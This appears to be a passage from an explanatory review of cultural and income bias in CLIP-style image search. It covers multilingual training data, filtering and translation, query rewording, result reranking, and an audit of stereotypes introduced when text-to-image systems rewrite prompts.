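In the study's tests, training on 100 billion pairs instead of 10 billion improved English image search slightly. For captions from COCO, a set of mostly Western photographs, the large model put the right picture first 40.7% of the time, up from 39.7%. The gain was larger in Bengali, where its success at finding the right caption for a picture rose from 38.8% to 43.3%. The Bengali test is the reverse of image search, but the result suggests that the model had learned more Bengali.

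Wang and colleagues also tested a common quality filter, which uses CLIP to keep the English pairs whose captions best match their pictures. The filtered data gave better results than a random English sample of the same size on Western tests, but worse results on tests of cultural diversity. Both sets were in English, so the filter can narrow the range of pictures even when the language stays the same.

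### Removing the English-only filter

Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the language filter in *No Filter*. They trained the same model on three versions of a Google web dataset: image-caption pairs in English, pairs in all languages, and those same pairs with the captions machine-translated into English. Each model processed 10 billion pairs, and the researchers repeated each run three times. This comes close to isolating the effect of scarce pictures.

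| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming household items (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Naming objects (GeoDE) | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Naming MaRVL's concepts | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| Naming landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Naming ImageNet photographs | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Finding the picture for an English caption (COCO) | 42.9% | 38.1% | 37.8% |
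| Finding the picture for an English caption (Crossmodal-3600) | 47.7% | 45.0% | 44.5% |

The largest gain was for landmarks. For example, the English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto, a mistake that training on Iranian web pages can easily correct. The gain for household items was much smaller, although they are closer to everyday searches. When the captions were left untranslated, the gain on Dollar Street was too small to distinguish from chance. The tests use English names, so training on translated captions has an advantage over training on the originals even when the pictures are identical.

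Poorer households benefited more than the average suggests. With English-only data, accuracy on Dollar Street ranged from 29.9% for the poorest households to 62.4% for the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated global data, the gap narrowed to 27.4 points. Some of this narrowing may come from worse results for rich households, because accuracy fell on pictures from North America and Europe.

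The English-only model scored highest in the tests that resemble search. Pouget and colleagues reported no statistically significant differences on Crossmodal-3600, but when they used captions by native speakers, translated into English, the English-only model found 56.5% of the pictures (± 1.3) and the model trained on all languages found 52.6% (± 1.2). Those ranges don't overlap, so the difference may be real.

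These search tests use largely Western pictures. Even Crossmodal-3600, which was meant to cover many regions, seems to contain a lot of tourist photographs, and 12 of its 100 pictures from the Arab world show cars. A model can therefore score lower on these tests without being worse at finding Thai houses. Still, a model that is better at naming can be worse at retrieval on these tests.

Naming compares several words for one picture, while search compares many pictures for one word. Suppose a model scores a picture of a stilt house 0.20 for "house" and 0.22 for "boat", so it names the picture wrongly. After training on Thai pictures, the scores are 0.26 and 0.20, and the name is correct. But if pictures of brick houses score 0.30 for "house", a search for that word in an index with 1,000 of them will still list them all before the stilt house, so the first page of results stays the same even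 though accuracy has improved.

A test of bias in image search would have to record where the top-ranked pictures come from. The GlobalRG benchmark in *From Local Concepts to Universals* does this by scoring how evenly the top results are spread across countries.

Builders can use global data without losing much accuracy on the usual tests. When Pouget and colleagues mixed five parts English data with one part translated global data, the model named 46.4% of landmarks and 70.3% of ImageNet photographs, the latter almost matching the English-only model. Training on global data first and finishing with English also worked, and it was better than the reverse order. SigLIP 2 cites this work for its own mostly English mixture.

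### Foreign pictures with English words

Nguyen and colleagues examined translation more closely, using the 128 million web images mentioned earlier. An invented example shows how translation can bring in a picture while removing its words:

1. A Thai website posts a photo of a stilt house with the caption บ้านริมน้ำ, "house by the water".
2. A quality filter trained mainly on English gives the pair a score of 0.15. The cut-off is 0.25, so the filter would drop it.
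3. The builder translates the caption into English first. The score rises to 0.30, and the pair stays.
4. The model learns to connect the stilt house with "house by the water", but never processes the Thai words.

In the real data, English pairs dominated the highest-scoring part of the collection before translation, but pairs from other languages were the majority afterwards. The researchers then trained a small CLIP model on each version. The search score in this table is an average over three English tests, and the last column is accuracy in the GeoDE region where the model did worst.

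| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet | Search | GeoDE, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English captions only, filtered | 16.0 million | 28.3% | 27.8% | 66.6% |
| Original captions, filtered | 25.6 million | 31.6% | 28.2% | 68.8% |
| The same pictures with translated captions | 25.6 million | 30.4% | 26.8% | 66.8% |
| Captions translated first, then filtered | 25.6 million | 32.9% | 29.6% | 70.9% |
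| Both filtered sets combined | 51.2 million | 33.6% | 30.1% | 72.5% |

The third row is the most informative. Translating the captions without changing the pictures made every score worse, probably because the translations were noisy. Scores improved only when the researchers filtered again after translation, which replaced about a third of the pictures. The new pictures seem to have helped despite the translation.

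In a separate comparison, translating before filtering raised GeoDE accuracy in every region, by 4.2 points on average and 5.5 points in Africa. African languages made up only a small part of the data, so the reason for Africa's gain isn't obvious. Some of the useful pictures may have come from African websites in French or Portuguese.

Search scores rose in this study but fell in *No Filter*, probably because the two had different amounts of English data. Nguyen and colleagues had only 16 million good English pairs, and the model would have trained on each one eight times, so new pictures could add a lot. Google had billions of pairs for *No Filter*. Both studies tested search with English captions and did not measure whose pictures ranked first.

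Translation preserves some cultural differences. Nguyen and colleagues compared sets of captions with a measure that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the same distribution of text. After the captions passed through translation software, two samples of English captions scored 0.96, while English and non-English captions scored 0.62, so the English and non-English captions still differed in content.

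But the resulting model has no Thai vocabulary. The researchers suggest adding other languages afterwards by training a new text encoder to copy the English one, as Carlsson and colleagues did. A Thai speaker could then search in Thai, and the results might include more stilt houses than before, but the model would again treat บ้าน as little more than a copy of "house". Ye and colleagues recommend collecting captions from native speakers where possible.

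### SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2

SigLIP 2 is a good test of what a small share of foreign data can do in a widely used model, although its builders also changed the training method. Tschannen and colleagues compared it with the first SigLIP at the same size and resolution. SigLIP 2 placed 44.4% of GeoDE photographs in the right world region, up from 36.2% for the first SigLIP. On Dollar Street, the income gap shrank only from 32.0 to 31.1 points.

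Search in other languages improved substantially. SigLIP 2 put the right picture first for 46.5% of captions across the 36 languages of Crossmodal-3600, up from 30.9%. This test measures search directly, and the improvement matters to people who don't search in English. But it doesn't show whether a search for "house" in those languages returns local houses or American ones.

A comparison of SigLIP 2 with mSigLIP, an earlier multilingual version with a smaller share of English data, suggests that training on more languages doesn't necessarily narrow the income gap. At the same size and resolution, mSigLIP was slightly better at multilingual search (50.0% against 48.1%), but its income gap was wider (31.6 points against 28.4).

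Changing the data helped more when developers targeted a specific bias. Wang and colleagues found that their models matched a random picture to "male" rather than "female" about 85% of the time. Training on 100 billion pairs instead of 10 billion made no difference. The first SigLIP had a similar bias toward "male". SigLIP 2's developers filtered the training data to weaken such associations, and the figure fell to about 57%.

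Most of MetaCLIP 2's captions are not in English. Chuang and colleagues found that adding the non-English captions lowered accuracy in English in models up to the size of OpenAI's largest CLIP. A larger model showed no such loss, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 80.5% to 81.3%. The trade-off in *No Filter* may therefore be partly due to the small size of its model.

The larger model also answered 57.4% of the questions in CVQA, which are about pictures from many countries, and found the right caption for 64.3% of the pictures in Crossmodal-3600, compared with 62.8% for mSigLIP. Chuang and colleagues call these the best results so far for this kind of model, and argue that keeping pictures from everywhere improves recognition of things specific to a region. As with Bengali in Google's study, though, the Crossmodal-3600 score is for finding captions for pictures, which is the reverse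 of image search.

### What extra languages leave out

Adding languages can also add less cultural content than one would expect. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to tag 5.6 million texts from datasets for training and testing chatbots. As languages were added to a dataset one by one, the texts kept covering more places, but the share with cultural content levelled off.

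How people collected the texts mattered more. In the Aya dataset, written by a multilingual community, 68% of the texts had cultural content, compared with 12% in Dolci Instruct, a partly synthetic collection with slightly more languages. The finding about places is firmer, because human annotators often disagreed about what counts as cultural. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 on culture and from 0.47 to 0.94 on places.

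These datasets contain no pictures, so they are only a loose guide to image search. A maths problem in Thai may contain nothing about Thailand, but a photo of a Thai kitchen shows a Thai stove even if the caption doesn't mention it.

A related weakness of captions is reporting bias, which means that people leave out what seems obvious or unimportant. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that only 0.1% of captions in a large English web dataset describe where one visible thing is in relation to another. They tested whether models could count objects, place them in space, put events in order and understand "not". A CLIP model trained on translated captions from many languages did no better than one trained without them, which suggests that speakers of other languages leave out the same things.

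None of these tests concerned culture, but a similar habit could affect captions of houses. Someone in Chiang Mai who posts a photo for friends has little reason to write "Thai" or "on stilts". If so, more Thai captions would teach a model more about the word บ้าน ("house"), but not much about the phrases a foreigner would use to find such a house.

Better instructions can get captioners to mention some of what they would otherwise leave out. Kamath and colleagues found that captioners describing the same photographs mentioned number and position two to three times as often when they followed the instructions from two newer datasets instead of COCO's. Dataset builders could probably get captioners to mention building materials or cooking fuel in the same way.

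### Buying the missing pictures

Collecting new photographs is expensive. Ignat, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Annotations on a Budget*, cite a fair price of about $1.08 per picture, not counting the researchers' time. They therefore looked for the combinations of object and country whose pictures differ most from those builders already have.

One study used photographs from Dollar Street and GeoDE of 94 objects and activities in 52 countries, which gave 1,501 combinations of a country and an object or activity. For each combination, it averaged the image embeddings and measured the cosine similarity to the average for the same object or activity in ImageNet and LAION. It did this with three models and selected the 422 combinations that scored below average with all three. Collecting 50 new pictures per combination would cost about $81,000 for all 1,501 and about $23,000 for the selected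 422.

The method has limitations. The researchers needed at least ten pictures to compute a useful average, so they discarded 3,329 of the original 4,830 combinations, though the places with the fewest pictures may need new ones most. A country's average can also look ordinary even when a third of its houses are unusual. Some differences are not cultural. The selection included medicine, spices and ceilings in the United States, perhaps because a photo of a medicine cabinet at home looks little like a product picture from the web.

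When there is no money for new pictures, Ignat and colleagues propose using pictures from other countries where the same object looks similar, and report that this improves model performance. Similarity has to be assessed separately for each object, since two countries with similar stoves may have very different houses. The added pictures could help a model recognise a Thai stilt house as a house, but a search for "house" will show it on the first page only if the model also ranks it above the brick ones.

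## Can better labels, queries or ranking reduce it without retraining?

Builders can make poorer and non-Western homes easier to find without retraining a model by changing the labels, the wording of the query or the order of the results. Most of these changes make results worse for some people, and several rely on short descriptions of a culture, which can be stereotypes.

### Labelling things by what they are for

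Dollar Street files a Western bed, a Nepali charpai (a wooden frame strung with rope or webbing) and a Malawian straw mat under the single topic "bed". *Culture Affordance Atlas* describes a relabelling that records both the name of the object in each photo and what people use it for. All three objects then share the use "sleeping", but each keeps its own name. The work took four steps:

1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote a short description of use for each of 270 topics, such as "object that provides a place to sleep".
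2. LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, wrote a caption for each photo.
3. GPT-4 picked out the object in the caption that served the use, such as "straw mat".
4. The researchers made random checks and corrected 1,458 object names by hand.

The resulting atlas links 46 functions to 288 objects in 367 pairs, each backed by at least one published source, usually an ethnographic one. An object can have several uses. Charcoal, for example, is cooking fuel in a photo from Togo and a tooth cleaner in one from Malawi.

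This is still label normalisation, but it groups objects by use and keeps their names. A search for "charpai" could return only charpais, while a search for something to sleep on could return all three objects. With a single class called "bed", only the broad search is possible.

On average across topics, 38.25% of the photos showed an object that didn't match the topic's name. That is far more than DeVries and colleagues' remarks about a few Dollar Street classes suggest. GPT-4o made the comparisons, so the figure may include photos where the caption named the wrong thing or the new name was only more specific. Twenty-one people in seven countries checked a sample of the descriptions of use and accepted 90% of them, but they weren't asked about the object names.

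The *Culture Affordance Atlas* also checked the class lists of seven well-known datasets for the atlas's 100 rarest objects. Open Images had 61 of them, ImageNet 8 and COCO 2. Its appendix names 34 that were in none of the seven, including the charpai, the clay stove and the washboard. The true number is probably smaller, because the 34 include "fragrance", which another dataset might call "perfume". But the charpai, like the concepts that native speakers chose for MaRVL, is an everyday thing that an English list can easily leave out.

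To test the new labels in search, the researchers queried CLIP with either a topic's name, such as "stove", or a description of its use, such as "an object that provides heat for cooking food". For a topic with 100 photos, they took the 100 highest-scoring pictures in the collection and counted how many belonged to that topic. Describing the use instead of naming the topic cut the recall gap between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 percentage points across topics. For SigLIP 2, the paper reports a cut of 11 points but also writes it as "11%", which could mean a relative reduction.

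But overall recall fell. The query "An object that cleans dishes and utensils" returned cooking utensils, probably because CLIP tends to respond to single nouns more than to whole sentences. If the gap narrows while overall recall falls, at least part of the narrowing almost certainly comes from worse results for richer homes.

Queries that combined the topic with its use, such as "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", worked better. Recall rose markedly for poorer homes and fell only slightly for richer ones. CLIP's scores, which normally rise with household income, became almost level across incomes. A search engine could store such phrases for common objects and add them to queries automatically. For "house", the phrase might be something like "a building that people live in". This might bring in more flats, but nothing in it favours a stilt house over a brick one.

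### Translating the query or naming a country

*Uplifting Lower-Income Data* tested whether people find local pictures more easily by searching in the local language. It used Dollar Street images and NLLB-CLIP-SigLIP, a dual encoder that covers 201 languages. The study machine-translated English queries into 40 languages and paired each country with its most widely spoken language other than English.

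In 35 of 39 countries, the translated queries found fewer photos of that country's poorer homes than the English ones did. Swahili queries raised recall by 1.5 points in Tanzania. French queries in Burkina Faso, Urdu in Pakistan and Hausa in Nigeria raised it by 1 point or less.

The local language seems to have had no special connection with local pictures. Of the 28 languages compared for each country, the country's own was best only in Indonesia and Pakistan. Chance alone would produce one or two such matches (39/28 ≈ 1.4). One would expect this result from a model that gives translations nearly the same embedding and makes some mistakes. The result is weak evidence about models such as MetaCLIP 2, which learned from captions in their original languages.

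Other queries stayed in English but mentioned wealth or poverty. The table shows average recall for the poorest and richest of four income groups:

| Query | Poorest homes | Richest homes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English, such as "cutlery" | 22.4% | 43.6% | 21.2 |
| Translated (average of 40 languages) | 20.2% | 36.1% | 15.9 |
| With a phrase such as "from a poor country" | 29.6% | 27.9% | −1.7 |
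| With a phrase such as "from a rich country" | 25.3% | 37.1% | 11.8 |
| With a neutral phrase such as "from a home" | 23.9% | 38.4% | 14.5 |

Every change in wording narrowed the gap, but translation did so while making the results worse for both groups, so a narrower gap alone doesn't show that a remedy works. Even "from a rich country" lowered recall for the richest homes. The researchers suggest that plain English queries match what the model learned as standard, and that any extra phrase moves the query away from it. The effects of the "rich" and neutral phrases were not statistically significant, so the small differences between those two rows mean little.

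The same caution applies to the 6-point cut from describing an object's use. Comparing these descriptions with equally long ones that don't mention the use would show how much of the cut comes from mentioning it.

Adding a country's name to the query, as in "cutlery from Cameroon", had a larger effect. It raised recall for that country's poorer homes in 38 of 42 countries, all except Bolivia, Brazil, Jordan and the United States. Across 39 countries, average recall for these homes rose from 30.3% to 41.6% with NLLB-CLIP-SigLIP and from 25.4% to 45.0% with CLIP. Queries naming Liberia or Cameroon returned images of leaves used as toilet paper, which the query without a country name had missed.

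But the model seems to use the country's name partly as a sign of income. When the researchers added the names of African countries, recall rose by an average of 9.4 points for photos of poorer African homes and fell by 5.4 points for photos of richer ones. Someone who searches for "kitchen in Nigeria" may therefore see too few middle-class Nigerian kitchens. Adding the country's name helps a dataset builder find missing photos of poor households, but in a general search engine it replaces one skewed prototype with another.

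### Describing how things look in each country

A more detailed query can describe how an object looks in a particular country. In *Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition*, Buettner, Malakouti and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3, an older OpenAI language model, how to recognise an object in a photo taken in a given country. They gave it one example, which described a Japanese bathtub as short and deep, square, and made of wood, plastic or steel. For homes in Jordan, its descriptions included "sandy colored stucco walls".

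The software turns each description into a query and averages the scores. If *d*₁ to *dₙ* are the *n* descriptions of an object in one country, the score of a picture is

score = (1/*n*) × [similarity(picture, *d*₁) + … + similarity(picture, *dₙ*)].

Averaging means that a house in Jordan can score well without having every typical feature. The researchers tested this on 95 kinds of Dollar Street object by asking CLIP to name each picture, using descriptions for the country where it was taken. These are the results for the most accurate of three versions of CLIP, averaged so that every kind of object counts equally:

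| Wording | Europe | Africa | Asia | Americas | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name only | 64.3% | 46.9% | 53.9% | 60.1% | 55.5% |
| General descriptions | 64.2% | 48.8% | 56.0% | 58.5% | 56.8% |
| Country's name | 63.9% | 49.6% | 55.7% | 59.3% | 56.6% |
| Descriptions for the country | 65.2% | 49.6% | 55.6% | 59.7% | 57.0% |
| Country's name and its descriptions | 65.5% | 50.8% | 56.0% | 59.7% | 57.4% |

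The most detailed wording raised accuracy by 3.9 points in Africa and lowered it slightly in the Americas, where many of the pictures come from the United States. The gap between Europe and Africa shrank from 17.4 points to 14.7. General descriptions produced much of the overall gain. Making them country-specific added only 0.2 points with this version of CLIP, but 1.2 with another.

Buettner and colleagues raised accuracy further by tuning the query itself. Their software learns four embeddings to place before the object's name, using 16 European pictures per object, and leaves CLIP unchanged. Training minimises

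loss = naming error + 4 × (1 − average similarity to the descriptions),

where the descriptions include the country's name and cover 49 countries outside Europe. The second term stops the learned query from fitting only European objects. In Africa, accuracy reached 57.2%, compared with 54.4% for the best earlier method of learning such queries. A version that used only the countries' names reached 56.8%, so the descriptions themselves added just 0.4 points there. "Homes" and "refrigerators" were among the objects that improved most, by at least 14 points over a standard way of learning such queries.

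These are naming tests, and the first experiment requires the location of each picture. A search engine may have the user's location but often lacks the photo's. If it treats a search from Amman as a search for houses in Jordan, the stucco description may help. When a pupil in Boston types "house", it would need a way to select which countries' descriptions to use.

The descriptions also need checking. For homes, GPT-3's descriptions included "mud" and "bright colors" mostly for African countries and "balcony" for European and Asian ones, although Lagos and Nairobi also have many balconies. Buettner and colleagues warn that a language model's descriptions can be wrong, imprecise or biased, and that CLIP's representations of some countries are probably exaggerated.

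### Reordering the results

A search engine can also leave the query alone and reorder the pictures. A common method, maximal marginal relevance, builds the page one picture at a time. At each step it chooses the picture with the highest value of

score = *w* × relevance − (1 − *w*) × greatest similarity to a picture already chosen,

where *w* sets how much relevance counts. Suppose that an index holds two similar brick houses and a stilt house, that *w* is 0.7, and that the first brick house is already at the top because it is the most relevant:

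| Picture | Relevance to "house" | Similarity to the first brick house | Score for second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second brick house | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.7 × 0.88 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.33 |
| Stilt house | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.7 × 0.70 − 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.40 |

The stilt house moves up to second place. With *w* at 0.9, the second brick house would stay ahead, 0.70 to 0.60. Both cases use the same model representation of "house" and differ only in the rule for filling the page.

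The result depends on how the software measures similarity. It may rate a sunlit brick house as more similar to a sunlit stilt house than to a brick house at night. Choosing dissimilar images could then fill the page with brick houses in different light.

Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization*, found this kind of problem with pictures of people. They collected Google's top 100 images for each of 96 occupations and compared ways of choosing 50 images from each set. A picture goes against the gender stereotype if it shows a woman in an occupation where most American workers are men, or a man in one where most are women.

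| Method | Against the gender stereotype | Dark-skinned people | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's order | 30% | 16% | 0.48 |
| Maximal marginal relevance | 35% | 9% | 0.48 |
| Control set | 45% | 17% | 0.38 |

Avoiding similar pictures did little to improve gender balance, and the share of dark-skinned people was lower than in Google's own results. The standard method also counts differences in background, pose and clothes as variety, so two pictures of white men can count as varied.

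The control set is Celis and Keswani's alternative. Someone chooses a small, visibly varied set of pictures, such as equal numbers of men and women with different skin tones. The software then gives each candidate a score for each control picture:

score = (1 − α) × distance from the query + α × distance from the control picture.

Lower scores are better here, and α was 0.5. The software picks the same number of top candidates for each control picture, so no one has to label the gender or skin colour of every image. Using software to guess gender and then balancing the results did worse, with only 36% of pictures going against the stereotype. But the control set also lowered similarity to the query from 0.48 to 0.38 and hardly changed the average share of dark-skinned people.

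For "house", the control set might contain a stilt house, a tower block, a courtyard house and a detached brick house. A set of faces would be useless for this query, so an engine would need different sets for different kinds of search. Someone would also have to choose the houses, and they would probably leave out the siheyuan, a Chinese courtyard house, if they had never heard of it.

*Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval* (2024) describes a way to bring the mix of groups in CLIP's results closer to an explicitly chosen target while keeping the pictures similar to the query. In tests on occupations and faces, the method balanced these two goals better than the methods it was compared with.

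Reordering by place is closer to what a search for houses needs. Sogi, Shibata and colleagues (2025), in *MS-DPPs*, combined the locations of photos with their appearance. Their method builds on the determinantal point process, which scores a whole set of pictures at once. For two pictures with relevances *r*₁ and *r*₂ and similarity *s*, the basic score is

score = *r*₁² × *r*₂² × (1 − *s*²).

If the first brick house has a relevance of 0.90, the two brick houses together score 0.90² × 0.88² × (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.06. The first brick house and the stilt house score 0.90² × 0.70² × (1 − 0.30²) ≈ 0.36, so the mixed pair ranks higher. Sogi and colleagues calculate a separate similarity for location and let the user set its weight.

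On about 22,500 photos of disasters, their method raised a combined measure of variety in appearance and location from 0.80 to 0.86. Average precision, which is higher when correct pictures appear near the top, fell from 0.79 to 0.76. Users can also reverse the setting to get varied-looking results from a small area. The same software could serve either diversity or local relevance, two of the standards for an unbiased page discussed earlier.

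The photos need known locations, which most web pictures lack. Reordering also can't bring in pictures from outside the list it starts with. Sogi and colleagues' software only reordered the first 200 pictures that another model had found. If an index has 1,000 brick houses that all score above the stilt houses, the first 200 will contain no stilt houses, and no value of *w* can bring one onto the page. A developer could reorder a longer list, which would be slower, or start with several queries that name different countries.

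Companies have used similar methods. *Representation Online Matters* (2023) reports that Pinterest, a site for finding and saving pictures, used visible skin tone to reorder search results and recommendations. *Smart Multi-Modal Search* (2024) reports that Adobe's engineers found too little visual variety when they ranked design templates by CLIP's scores alone for broad queries such as "wedding invitation". They settled on giving CLIP about two thirds of the weight and the existing ranking one third, and users clicked on more of the results. Both cases show that large services can change the order of results without replacing the model, but neither shows that wedding pictures came from more cultures.

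### Letting users choose

Users can do some of this themselves. Google's advanced image search has a region option, which Mandal and colleagues used in their study of faces. They propose combining several language-region pairs to make a dataset more varied. A person looking for houses could do the same by searching for "house", *casa* and บ้าน with a different region each time.

This gives people more control than an automatic guess does, but they have to know that something is missing and find the right words. Typing a country's name is easier, but Mandal and colleagues warn that it can bring its own stereotypes. For example, a search for "Egypt" returns pyramids, and earlier dataset builders who searched for "Asian boy" got mostly East Asian children. They add that an English query such as "Farmers in Thailand" mainly finds pictures from English-language websites, so the results show Thailand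 as English speakers present it.

How well a country's name works in a query also depends on the model. In the 3XCM tests, country names in Thai had little effect on CLIP's results, so a Thai speaker using that model would have to search in English to find a Japanese train.

### When software rewrites the query

The most convenient remedy would be to have a language model add the country, the use or the description to the query automatically. Commercial image generators often do something similar already, using a language model to expand the user's prompt before generating a picture. Most users can't see the expanded prompt or turn this step off.

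Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) audited this step in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, using a benchmark called WORLDVIEW. They wrote 280 prompts about everyday situations, such as "a living room", with 20 of the prompts about housing. They submitted each one in English without a place, and then in 31 combinations of a language and a place, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. This made 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. They tested OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image 1.5 and Google's Imagen 4.

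The first measure compares the rewritten prompts with and without a place:

markedness = 1 − cosine similarity(rewritten prompt without a place, rewritten prompt with a place).

The United States had the lowest scores in all three systems, from 0.21 to 0.31, so the version that named no place was closest to an American one. Finland, in Finnish, scored up to 0.47. Some difference between places is desirable, since a Finnish living room needn't look American, but it is a problem when the difference consists of the same few words every time.

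A second measure, the flattening score, therefore looks at the words the software added:

flattening = (share of added words distinctive to the place + share of prompts with at least one of the ten most distinctive words) / 2.

If 20% of the words are distinctive and the top ten appear in 90% of the prompts, the score is 0.55. Swiss and Nordic places scored highest, which shows that rich countries are stereotyped in this way too. Words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" appeared in their prompts on almost any subject. Prompts for Egypt included "pyramid" and "sphinx", and those for Mexico included "sombrero" and "cactus".

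Urman and colleagues tested whether the rewriting changed the pictures by giving the original and rewritten prompts to two open image generators that don't rewrite prompts themselves. A vision-language model then described the pictures. With the rewritten prompts, the flattening score of the descriptions rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for one generator and from 0.85 to 0.98 for the other. Only the rewritten prompts produced kangaroos and the outback in the Australian pictures, and pubs and cobblestones in the British ones.

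This is good evidence that rewriting prompts can cause stereotypes, because only the prompt changed. The main test covered only the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, with prompts rewritten by one system. A smaller test on Switzerland had similar results. The generators also produced stereotypes without rewriting, as pictures of India included bindis (forehead marks) and dhotis (wrapped garments) even with the original prompts.

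The finding may carry over to search if an engine rewrites queries in the same way. Suppose an index has 1,000 photos of Finnish houses, 300 of them in snow, and the model scores them all about equally for "house in Finland". About 6 of the first 20 results will show snow. If the engine changes the query to "wooden house in Finland, snow, pine trees", all 20 may show snow, because the index has enough snowy houses to fill the page. The results for African country names suggest that even a short addition can shift a search towards a stereotype.

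There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect in search. An image generator has to produce every detail of a living room, so it can be useful for its software to add furniture, weather and decoration. A search engine only has to find existing photos, and synonyms may be enough for that. It can also keep the original query and use the rewritten one for only part of the results page. Except for the English baseline, the WORLDVIEW prompts all named a place, whereas someone who types บ้าน does not.

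Builders could check their own engine by sending both versions of each query to the same index and comparing the first 20 pictures. For "house in Finland", they would count snow, building types and signs of wealth as well as Finnish locations, because results can score high on local relevance and still be stereotyped.
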